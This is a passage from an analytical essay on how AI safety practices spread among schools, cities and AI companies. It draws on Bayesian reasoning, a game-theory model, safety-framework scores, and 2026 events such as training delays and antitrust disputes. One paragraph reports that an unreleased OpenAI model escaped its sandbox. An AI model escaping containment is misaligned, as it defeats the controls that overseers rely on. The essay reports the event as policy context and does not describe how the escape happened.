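Suppose 60% of adopters get good results if a practice works, and 30% get good results by luck if it doesn't. An organization that sees a 30% chance that the practice works should raise its estimate to 46% on hearing that one adopter, picked at random, did well. Now suppose ten organizations tried the practice and only those with good results published. At least one success story is then almost certain if the practice works and 97% likely if it doesn't, so learning that one exists should raise the estimate from 30% to just under 31%.

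Gilardi and colleagues assumed that the hospital reform would take five years to reach half its effect and about ten to reach nearly all of it. A company may replace its AI model within months, and then the evidence is about a product that nobody uses anymore. If the safety chief in the earlier example counts each of the other hospital's 200 notes as half a note after one model change, the chief's 92% belief falls to about 70%. After a second change, each note counts as a quarter and the belief falls to just under 50%, which is no longer enough to justify the checklist.

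Evidence about people and procedures should stay useful longer than evidence about a particular model. If a hospital finds that nurses stop reading a checklist after three weeks, that will probably still be true with the next model, while a filter tuned to the current model's typical mistakes may be useless by then.

Large deployers, like professional legislatures, have expert staff. Their data analysts and safety staff can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. A small school district may have one technology coordinator and probably relies more on copying other organizations, as the smaller cities in the 2008 study did.

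Incentives make it harder for organizations of any size to learn from others' results. A hospital manager who chose an AI tool has little reason to look for evidence that another hospital's safeguards are better. Shipan and Volden say that fear of appearing weak or indecisive can lead politicians to make bad choices. An executive who has publicly promised to move fast on AI is under similar pressure.

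### When success is a quiet year

Even a deployer with open data, patience and a good analyst may be unable to learn whether a practice prevents serious harm. When a safeguard is meant to prevent rare events and none occur, usually none would have occurred without it either.

Imagine that 2% of deployers have a serious AI incident in any given year and that some practice halves the rate to 1% (again, invented numbers). To find out whether it does, researchers compare a group of organizations with the practice and a group without it. The standard formula for the size of each group is:

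$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.02 and $p_2$ is 0.01. The 1.96 means that a practice with no effect would appear to make a difference in only 5% of such studies. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). The study needs about 2,300 deployer-years in each group, where a deployer-year is one organization observed for one year. If a thousand organizations took part, half with the practice and half without, the study would take more than four and a half years.

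Smaller comparisons are close to useless. With 100 hospitals in each group for a year, researchers would expect one incident in the group with the practice and two in the group without it. In about two out of five of these comparisons, chance would give the group with the practice at least as many incidents as the other. If the practice prevented only a quarter of incidents instead of half, researchers would need about 10,800 deployer-years in each group to detect the effect.

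Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion for a single organization. A year without an incident is only 1.01 times as likely if the practice works, so it should raise a 30% belief that the practice works to 30.2%. An incident is half as likely if the practice works, so it should lower the same 30% belief to about 18%. It would take 68 quiet years to offset one incident. An official who abandons a practice after a single incident elsewhere may be overreacting, but a colleague's report of a quiet year is almost no evidence for adopting one.

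These figures also assume that the two groups are otherwise alike and report incidents with equal honesty. Organizations that adopt a safeguard early are probably more careful in other ways, which would make the safeguard look more effective than it is. Some safeguards also increase the number of recorded incidents. A hospital that begins auditing its AI-written notes will find the kinds of errors that other hospitals have but don't know about.

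The numbers improve quickly as the outcome becomes more common. Detecting a practice that halves a 20% yearly rate takes about 200 deployer-years per group, and one that halves the rate of errors in notes can show its worth in a few hundred notes. So deployers can learn from one another about practices aimed at frequent, countable problems:

- checks on AI-written notes, summaries or translations
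- rules for when a chatbot must hand a customer to a person
- training that is supposed to make staff catch more of a tool's mistakes

They can also learn what a practice costs and whether staff keep it up, which needs no incidents at all.

The effects of practices meant to prevent rare disasters are harder to detect. If one in a thousand deployers has a disaster each year, detecting that a practice halves that rate takes about 47,000 deployer-years of data with the practice and as many without it. Even at a yearly rate of 2%, the 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025 would need almost two centuries to supply the data for one of the two groups.

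Organizations that rarely see a disaster can measure something more frequent instead. A hospital can plant false allergies in test records and count how many its reviewers catch, and a company can rehearse shutting down a misbehaving system and time it. Near-miss reports also give organizations more events to learn from. In each case, someone has to argue that doing well on the measure makes the disaster less likely, since reviewers who catch planted errors may still miss the unusual one that kills a patient. A deployer can learn from another company's rehearsal that the shutdown took forty minutes because the only engineer with access was on vacation, whereas the company's years without a disaster don't show whether its plan is any good.

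## Copying prominent peers and shared templates

An official who can't find out which safeguards work may still have to publish an AI policy before the school year starts. The easy option is to write something similar to what respected organizations have published.

When organizations in the same field grow alike, sociologists call it institutional isomorphism. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained the idea in a 1983 article, "The Iron Cage Revisited". According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell used to see brightly dressed students change into muted business clothes in the bathrooms before job interviews.

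DiMaggio and Powell traced the similarity among organizations to three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others that an organization depends on. Mimetic pressure arises when an organization is unsure what to aim for or how to get there, so copying a respected one feels safe. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training tend to approach problems the same way wherever they work. It can make organizations alike even if none of them copies another. For example, two school technology directors who took the same course may write similar AI policies without having read each other's.

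Beckert (2010) notes that research in this tradition focuses much more on how organizations become similar than on how they diverge, partly because of DiMaggio and Powell's influence.

### How officials judge a model

The best account of why officials copy other governments comes from pension reform. In most public pension systems, today's workers pay for today's retirees. Chile replaced its system with individual savings accounts run by private companies, and from the late 1980s nine other Latin American countries introduced private pensions inspired by Chile's. Drawing on interviews in Bolivia, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru, Weyland's *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform* (2007) attributes this spread to officials' reliance on three mental shortcuts that psychologists had already documented.

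Availability is the habit of giving too much weight to vivid information that happens to be at hand. Helga Salinas, then budget director at Bolivia's finance ministry, was looking for a way to contain the cost of pensions when she heard José Piñera, the father of Chile's reform, speak at a business conference, and the idea "clicked". European countries were developing a scheme that tied each pension to the worker's own contributions without the huge cost of switching to private funds, but the Bolivian and Salvadoran reformers never seriously considered it.

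Weyland uses "representativeness" to mean reading too much into a small sample or a coincidence. Chile's private funds returned an average of 13.81% a year from 1981 to 1994, and many reformers took this as proof that private pensions were better. From 1994 to 2003, the funds averaged 6.37%. The high figures also left out fees. Between 1981 and 2000, the annual return was 11.1%, but only 7.34% for lower earners once researchers counted commissions.

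Anchoring means starting from whatever is given and adjusting too little. People guess a much higher product for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 than for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. A leading member of Peru's reform team told Weyland, "We took 90 percent" directly from Chile. Bolivia kept the private accounts at the core of the Chilean system but changed other parts. It let in only two pension companies for the first five years, because it had too few workers with formal jobs to support more, and it added a yearly payment of $248 for everyone over 65.

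The countries with the fewest pension specialists copied Chile's pension system most closely, although their small formal labor markets made them a poor match for it. Costa Rica had far more expertise. It commissioned a plan from the head of Chile's pension regulator, rejected it, and then consulted the main architect of Uruguay's more moderate system, which combined public and private pensions. Brazil reformed its public system instead.

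The comparison covers only five countries, and they differed in more than expertise. Weyland acknowledges that Bolivia, El Salvador and Peru also had weak pension agencies and presidents who could push a reform through. The Peruvian official who gave the 90% figure thought Peru would have privatized its pensions even without Chile's example.

Weyland's reformers had a real problem and believed that Chile's results were good, so by the definition used so far they were learning, though badly, rather than following a fashion. The boundary between learning and emulation is less sharp than it looks. In Meseguer's model, governments that weigh evidence rationally also pay special attention to nearby countries and strong performers, so the order in which countries adopted a reform can't show whether officials thought carefully about it. Weyland's interviews are better evidence because they cover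 what officials read, whom they met and what they ignored.

### What state education departments borrowed

State guidance on AI in schools offers the most detailed look at copying in AI policy. Memon and colleagues collected 1,539 pages of this guidance and traced 5,351 references in it to 328 sources. Most of the documents cite TeachAI, and 44% cite another nonprofit, Code.org. These sources are not independent of each other, since Code.org helped launch TeachAI and the two wrote TeachAI's toolkit for schools with Digital Promise, a third nonprofit that many states cite.

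Wyoming's guidance uses TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Memon and colleagues used software to compare the texts and found 88 nearly identical sentences and 6,239 shared runs of ten words. The number of runs makes the copying look more extensive than it was, because the runs overlap and a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them.

When states cite other states, they tend to cite a few that published early, notably Oregon and Washington. Early documents have had more time to be cited, and the study does not adjust for this. Memon also helped write Washington's guidance, as the paper discloses.

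Apart from the nonprofits and federal law, the states mostly cited different sources. Two-thirds of the sources appear in only one state's guidance. On average, two states share about one in eight of the sources that either cites, and states in the same region share no more than states in different regions. Much of what the documents have in common could come from law rather than copying. Twenty-nine of them cite FERPA, the federal student privacy law, which applies to all the states, and 97% cover data privacy.

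Memon and colleagues then asked whether states wrote guidance to suit their own circumstances. For instance, they expected states with more rural residents to be more likely to discuss rural students.

| Group | Median share in states whose guidance mentions the group | Median share in states whose guidance doesn't | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural population | 16.6% | 28.1% | 0.18 |
| English learners | 9.4% | 7.3% | 0.35 |
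| Students with disabilities | 15.2% | 16.6% | 0.83 |
| Native students | 10.3% | 0.4% | 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real relationship. Only the result for Native students stands out. The states that discussed rural students were, if anything, less rural than the others. School spending, broadband access, the share of students from low-income families and the share of Democrats in the legislature also made no significant difference to what the guidance covered.

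The data fit Memon and colleagues' worry that heavy use of the same nonprofits makes guidance less specific to each state, but they are too weak to show that states ignored their circumstances. Fifteen documents mention rural or underserved students and 21 don't, and with groups that small a test will usually miss any difference much below one standard deviation. The association between party and mentioning rural students was close to significant (p = 0.051). The coding also recorded only whether a document mentioned a topic, so one sentence counted as much as a chapter.

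Local people took part in the process. Twenty-two documents credit contributors, 565 people in all, and 43% of those with a known employer worked for schools or districts. Only seven of the 22 credit anyone from a nonprofit. Nonprofits influenced the documents almost entirely through what the writers read.

### Adoption and reference

Memon and colleagues tried to distinguish using a document from merely citing it. They used software to search for the names and acronyms of other states and their education departments, and to highlight nearby phrases such as "adapted from" and "modeled on." One of the researchers then read every passage. Of the 65 candidates, three were false matches, such as Ohio's remark that a roadmap was written for California schools, and a fourth cited a Pennsylvania law rather than guidance.

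North Dakota used North Carolina's implementation roadmap and credited it, which counted as an explicit adoption. An entry in a bibliography or a list of useful links counted only as a reference. The distinction was not always obvious. The coder first classed two of the eight adoptions as references, although the writers had openly acknowledged borrowing or adapting the material, and moved them to adoptions on a second reading. Only one person did the coding, so there are no second coder's judgments to compare.

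Citations also don't show uncredited borrowing, and a long bibliography can be mistaken for wide influence, so the comparison of wording matters. Utah's guidance, for example, cites no other state, but part of it is adapted from TeachAI text.

### The same pattern in cities and ethics codes

City and county governments borrow too. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on technology policy, examined AI policies from 21 cities and counties. Maddy Dwyer, one of the researchers, told Route Fifty in *How local governments are keeping AI under control* that localities had largely developed their policies by borrowing language and content from other governments and organizations. The policies draw on federal, state and other local guidance, according to the summary in the Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government*.

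The CDT study shows that borrowing is common among governments that published a policy, but it does not measure how many governments have published one. Route Fifty's *How local governments can prioritize responsible AI adoption* (2025) repeats a claim that CDT found public AI policies in only 21 of roughly 22,000 cities and counties. CDT's summary describes 21 documents that the researchers chose to analyze, not a national count.

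*Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a post on the University of North Carolina's local government law blog, Coates' Canons, describes the borrowing less favorably. It reports substantially similar terms in a number of state and local AI policies, including some that seemed "impractical, illogical, or unnecessary". The post also questions the very common rule that employees disclose when they have used generative AI. It is unclear whether such a rule covers internal messages, or a first draft that an employee later rewrote. At least a dozen of the CDT localities address disclosure in some form.

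Shared wording in AI policy is older than ChatGPT. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared ethics principles published by companies, governments and research institutions. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they covered 84 sets, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18, and more than a third came from the United States or Britain.

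The 84 AI ethics documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. No principle appeared in all of them, and they disagreed substantially about what the five meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. For example, a company and a ministry could both promise transparency when one meant publishing its source code and the other meant putting a notice on a website. The study did not test who had influenced whom, so some of the convergence may reflect a shared vocabulary of ethics rather than copying.

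### What copying saves and what it costs

The case for copying is strongest for small organizations. Pennsylvania has 2,555 municipalities, and nearly 90% have fewer than 10,000 residents (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026, *AI reached local governments before policy did*). In such places a handful of employees do everything from procurement to payroll. They will not research AI risks from scratch, so without a template they may have no policy, or one written by a chatbot. The local government AI policy that ChatGPT wrote for the Coates' Canons post had 28 sections, many of them redundant, and included decisions on which uses to allow and how risky each one was.

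Templates are likely to be better when people who do the job write them. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies founded by the City of San José, invites other agencies to "borrow, edit, and adopt" its templates.

Organizations that copy a template also copy its omissions. Suppose ten towns each write their own AI policy, and each has a 30% chance of forgetting something important, such as what to do when a tool leaks residents' data (the numbers are invented). On average three towns will have the gap, but the chance that all ten have it is about one in 170,000. If all ten instead copy one template that has a 10% chance of the same gap, the average falls to one town, so copying is the better choice for each town. But there is then a one in ten chance that every town has the gap, in which case no town can notice it by looking at its neighbors.

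The state school guidance has common gaps. Memon and colleagues found that 86% of the documents promote personalized learning without giving an example of software that provides it. Fewer than half discuss funding, and only 22% mention AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship. The states could have overlooked the same things independently, so copying may not be the reason. But if a widely used template had covered funding properly, many more states probably would have too.

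Copied guidance also goes out of date. Wyoming took its definitions from a version of Washington's guidance that Washington has since replaced. Memon and colleagues found that recently updated documents were more likely to cover AI companions, but only 47% of the documents include a commitment to regular reviews.

When organizations all use the same text, they lose differences they could have learned from. San José prohibits several kinds of AI use, including emotion analysis and social scoring. Long Beach also names prohibited products, among them DeepSeek and Otter.ai, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A list of named products may be easier for staff to follow, or it may be out of date within months. Other cities can find out by watching both, which they couldn't do if every city had the same policy. Rhode Island's school guidance recommends writing a maximum price into AI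 contracts because prices keep changing, an idea that a standard template might not have included.

How well copying works depends largely on whether people edit what they copy. The Coates' Canons post recommends starting from a template and adjusting it for state law, staff, budget and tolerance for risk. But Weyland found that the officials with the least expertise edited least, and mostly made minor changes. Alabama's guidance includes a policy for districts to complete, with a blank for the district's name and a commitment to keep a register of risky AI systems and the people responsible for them. A district could fill in its name and never create the register. Small agencies have the most to gain from a template but are the least likely to notice its flaws.

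A sensible compromise is a template that fills in the parts that rarely need to differ, such as definitions and summaries of federal law, and leaves visible blanks for decisions about which uses to allow and who checks them. That would save most of the work and keep some variation among agencies. Nobody seems to have tested whether agencies make better decisions with such a template than with a finished one.

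### Signs of learning in a text

Identical wording doesn't rule out learning. A careful official might compare five cities' results, choose the best policy and paste it in unchanged. An official who copied a policy for its prestige might add a paragraph about evidence afterward. Some features of a text are more informative than its overall similarity to another:

- reasons that refer to results, such as how many errors a review step caught
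- selective borrowing, where the writers keep the rules that worked elsewhere and drop those that failed
- changes to central rules, like Costa Rica's, and not only to names and details
- inherited mistakes, such as a rule that refers to a department the town doesn't have

The first three suggest learning, while an inherited mistake is good evidence that nobody read the text closely. In a report with Brown University, the ACLU (2026) describes AI bills as borrowing and refining one another's language. The refinements are worth studying because a changed clause means someone at least thought about it.

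Revisions may be even more useful. Seattle published an AI policy in 2023 and updated it after nearly 40 pilot programs. Its chief technology officer said the new version builds on lessons from those pilots, Smart Cities Dive reported. Other cities could learn from them too if Seattle explained which pilot and which problem prompted each new rule. Memon and colleagues compared only the latest version of each state's guidance, so we can't tell from their data whether states changed a rule after it had worked badly somewhere.

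A stronger test would follow one rule through many policies. If disclosure rules proved unworkable in several cities and later adopters dropped or rewrote them, that would be hard to explain as emulation. If later adopters knew about the problems and still copied the rules unchanged, learning would be an unlikely explanation. Drafts, emails and interviews could show what they knew. Interviews with Wyoming's officials could also show which other templates they read before choosing TeachAI's, and what would have led them to reject it.

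## Competition between AI companies

Unlike a school district that adopts a strict AI policy, an AI company that spends six extra weeks testing a model can lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. Whether a costly safety practice spreads among AI companies therefore depends partly on what each company expects the others to do.

### A game with two companies

In an example with invented numbers, two AI companies each earn $100 million and are considering a long safety test before every release. The test costs $10 million. A company that tests while the other doesn't releases late and loses $20 million in sales, of which the other company picks up $8 million and smaller competitors the rest. But an accident at either company would bring lawsuits and new rules for both, so each company that tests makes both of them $15 million better off. Customers, job candidates or regulators may also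 reward a company for testing.

| What company A earns ($ million) | No reward | Reward of 8 | Reward of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 120 | 128 | 140 |
| Only A tests | 85 | 93 | 105 |
| Only B tests | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| Neither tests | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without a reward, A earns more by skipping the test whatever B does. It earns 123 instead of 120 if B tests, and 100 instead of 85 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so neither tests, although both would earn more if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

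With a reward of 20, A earns more by testing whatever B does, and the practice spreads without any agreement.

With a reward of 8, each company waits for the other. If B tests, A earns 128 by testing and 123 by skipping, so A would match B. If B doesn't test, A earns 93 by going first and 100 by holding back. The practice can stall for years even though both companies would prefer a world where both test. What A does depends on $p$, the probability it gives to B testing. Testing pays when

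$$p > \frac{15-R}{12}$$

where $R$ is the reward in millions of dollars. With a reward of 8, A has to be more than 58% sure of B. Above 15, A needs no confidence in B at all, and below 3 even certainty isn't enough.

When each company is willing to adopt a safety practice if its rivals do, they can solve the problem by convincing each other that they will, for example by publishing commitments and letting outsiders check them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by skipping the practice whatever its rivals do, so somebody has to change the payoffs. Real companies compete repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that cheats, but they also have several rivals, which makes cheating harder to spot.

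In a July 2026 statement calling for government help, employees of the leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

### From one framework to twelve

Frontier safety frameworks are the best-documented case of a practice spreading among AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish frameworks of their own, and four more signed later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

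Companies have revised these documents repeatedly. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI on the second version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind on version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework.

METR checked the 12 documents for nine elements. All 12 cover safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and how the company will update the policy. Eleven cover protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Seven commit to testing that draws out everything a model can do.

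This is roughly the order the game predicts. Protecting the weights also protects the company's most valuable property, so it benefits the company whatever rivals do. Halting development hurts a company most when its rivals carry on. But the difference is only 11 documents to eight, and some companies may have left out halting for other reasons. Cohere, for example, focuses more on risks in particular uses of AI than on catastrophes.

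### What the frameworks commit companies to

Counting the subjects a document covers makes companies look better than they are, because one vague sentence can count as coverage. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

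The paper also calculates a score for an imaginary company that follows the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, if one company has internal auditors but no chief risk officer, and another has a risk officer but no auditors, each scores 50% on those two criteria, and a company that copied both practices would score 100%. Across all 65 criteria, the imaginary company scores 54%.

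| Part of the framework | Best existing practices combined | Median company | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treating risk | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risk | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analyzing and evaluating risk | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The 54% figure separates practices that no company has adopted from practices that have failed to spread. The median company is 82 points short of a perfect score. For 46 of those points, no company has written down a better practice that others could copy. The other 36 points, a bit less than half of the shortfall, are for practices described in a competitor's public document. A company can read that document for free, and it can hardly call a practice impossible when a rival has committed to it.

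The gap is widest in governance, which has the oldest methods. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow these methods from other industries, while the science of analyzing AI risk is still developing. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer is 0%. Anthropic scores 75%, and three other companies mention a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies score 0% on internal audit.

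A risk officer's salary is trivial for these companies, so cost alone can't explain why the role hasn't spread. Companies may be more reluctant to give the officer the power to stop a launch, because they could lose weeks to a rival each time the officer objected.

These scores have several limitations. They measure what companies have written, and a company may do much more or much less than it writes. The scorers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and had to use their own judgment about vague passages. Taking the best of 12 scores on every criterion also pushes the 54% up, because it picks up scores that were mistakenly generous. A practice that suits Anthropic may not suit a chip company like NVIDIA. A single round of scoring shows a gap but not whether it is closing, so "stalled" is a fair word mainly because the first framework was already two years old.

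Companies also have a reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. California now requires large developers to publish these frameworks and can fine them for violating their own, so precise commitments put them at greater risk of a fine.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety frameworks account for competition. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

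A clause like this is reasonable in the waiting game because it protects the company that goes first from earning 93 while its rival earns 123. But it also allows every company to follow the least careful one. If two companies have such clauses and each believes the other has skipped a precaution, both can relax their safeguards without breaking a promise.

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which the researchers warn could weaken standards collectively. For example, if each company allows itself a release up to 5% riskier than the riskiest product on the market, ten successive releases at that limit would make the riskiest product 63% riskier than at the start, without any company exceeding the limit.

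They also found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific when revised, without clear justification. A company may have good reasons to drop a commitment, for instance because a test turned out to be useless. But some companies publish no record of what they changed and why, so outsiders can't tell whether the reasons were good, and other companies can't learn which tests didn't work.

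Companies can retreat from their safety commitments without revising them, because most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development and often don't make clear who would decide.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that competition can also raise standards. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. His main example is hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that the same sometimes happens with customers and the media.

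The game represents this as a reward for the company that tests. A reward above 15 would be enough by itself to make a company test first. A smaller one can work if the first company cares about safety for its own sake. With a reward of 8, A loses 7 by going first, so its management will do it only if it values going first at more than $7 million. B then earns more by matching. With no reward, B earns 123 by letting A test alone, so A's example doesn't change B's choice. The strategy therefore works only if rivals are already close to willing to test.

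Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but the timing doesn't suggest that hiring was the main cause. METR found only three frameworks to study in August 2024, almost a year after the first. The other nine came after companies had publicly promised governments in Seoul that they would publish them. Some companies may have published to keep that promise, others to look like their peers or to please recruits, and the dates don't show which.

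The contents of the frameworks are harder to reconcile with a race to the top. If staff and customers strongly rewarded careful practices, the best ones should have spread, and the median company would not be 36 points below what its rivals had collectively shown to be possible. Companies would also rarely weaken their commitments. Competition may have helped make frameworks normal, but it has done much less to promote their more demanding parts.

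Amodei's evidence also comes from an interested party. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a rival that becomes "much more interested" in a practice hasn't necessarily adopted it. Mowshowitz (2026) adds, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice they don't care much about, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. Records of why people turned down job offers could help settle this, if companies shared them. If the hiring explanation is right, practices that candidates mention often should spread faster than practices that are just as hard to adopt but that candidates never mention.

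Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic has to build leading models to have this influence, which encourages rivals to race on capability as well as safety. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

### The training delay of 2026

In the same essay, on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security around the model's weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

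Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

OpenAI had slowed down earlier, for a different reason. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. Lotz dates the delay to September. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro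 plan, and a training pause probably costs less when paying customers need the chips.

If either company followed the other, Anthropic followed OpenAI. But OpenAI was reacting to its own model's escape, and Anthropic says it acted in advance, so the two delays could easily be independent. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. Lotz reports no new delay at OpenAI that day. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) do not appear to have announced matching delays by early December.

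A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that holding back pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland estimates that if it applied throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the previous AI model,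 which is only slightly worse. Because both estimates come from the same forecasting model, their rough agreement adds little confidence, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

Anthropic delayed training to improve its security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. The figure of two or three days doesn't measure how much safer the company's next model will be, and nobody has published an estimate of that benefit. This is a serious gap for rivals deciding whether to match the delay, because they can see how it affected Anthropic's schedule but not how much it improved safety.

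### A standards body and the antitrust question

Companies that are waiting for each other to adopt safety practices could end the wait by agreeing on common rules. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association that has analyzed what safety frameworks have in common. Members share some safety information through it, but it does not police them.

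A stronger body is now in preparation. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the United States create an organization, probably funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination that month (The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*).

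Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a body, tentatively given that name, that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they went ahead without it. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It appears not to have launched by early December, when OpenAI was still calling its November 30 proposals a starting point for shared standards.

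The plan borrows from FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA works because a federal agency supervises it and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong, so a firm it expels can lose its business. The AI companies haven't said what their authority could do to a member that broke the rules, or to a company that never joined. Common tests and certified auditors would still help in the waiting game, where a company mainly needs to know that its rivals are testing too, but they would do little in the prisoner's dilemma, where a company skips the test even when it trusts its rival to test.

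Smaller companies suspect another motive, and Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere had the lowest score in SaferAI's study and would probably have to change a lot to meet a demanding standard, but its complaint could still be right. Large companies can more easily afford expensive tests, and rules written by three market leaders may well suit them.

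Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer, and a pact to slow development looks a lot like that. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. Huamani reports that they object to an agreement, which they say reduces the value of what they pay for, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

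A judge might find this hard. In the game, both companies earn more when both test than when neither does, and their accounts would look the same whether the extra profit came from fewer accidents or from weaker competition.

The companies disagreed about whether they needed antitrust permission to coordinate. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would require a waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to coordinate on safety, and cited airlines as a precedent (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*). Yet AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request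 "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Opinion outside the companies is just as divided. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

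The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree about. Airlines can share information about engine faults without agreeing to fly fewer planes, and AI companies can probably share testing methods in the same way. An agreement about when to train the next model is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, but it would also do the most to stop companies from waiting for one another to act.

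A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect only the sharing of information, on subjects such as loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Under it, OpenAI could tell Anthropic and Google how its model got out of the sandbox, but the three companies would need another legal basis to agree on how long to wait before training their next models.

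## Laws, procurement rules and official standards

A law can stop rival AI companies from waiting for each other to adopt a safety test, because each company knows the others have to run it too. Legislators often take such rules from the few cities or companies that tried them first, and the law then extends the practice to everyone it covers.

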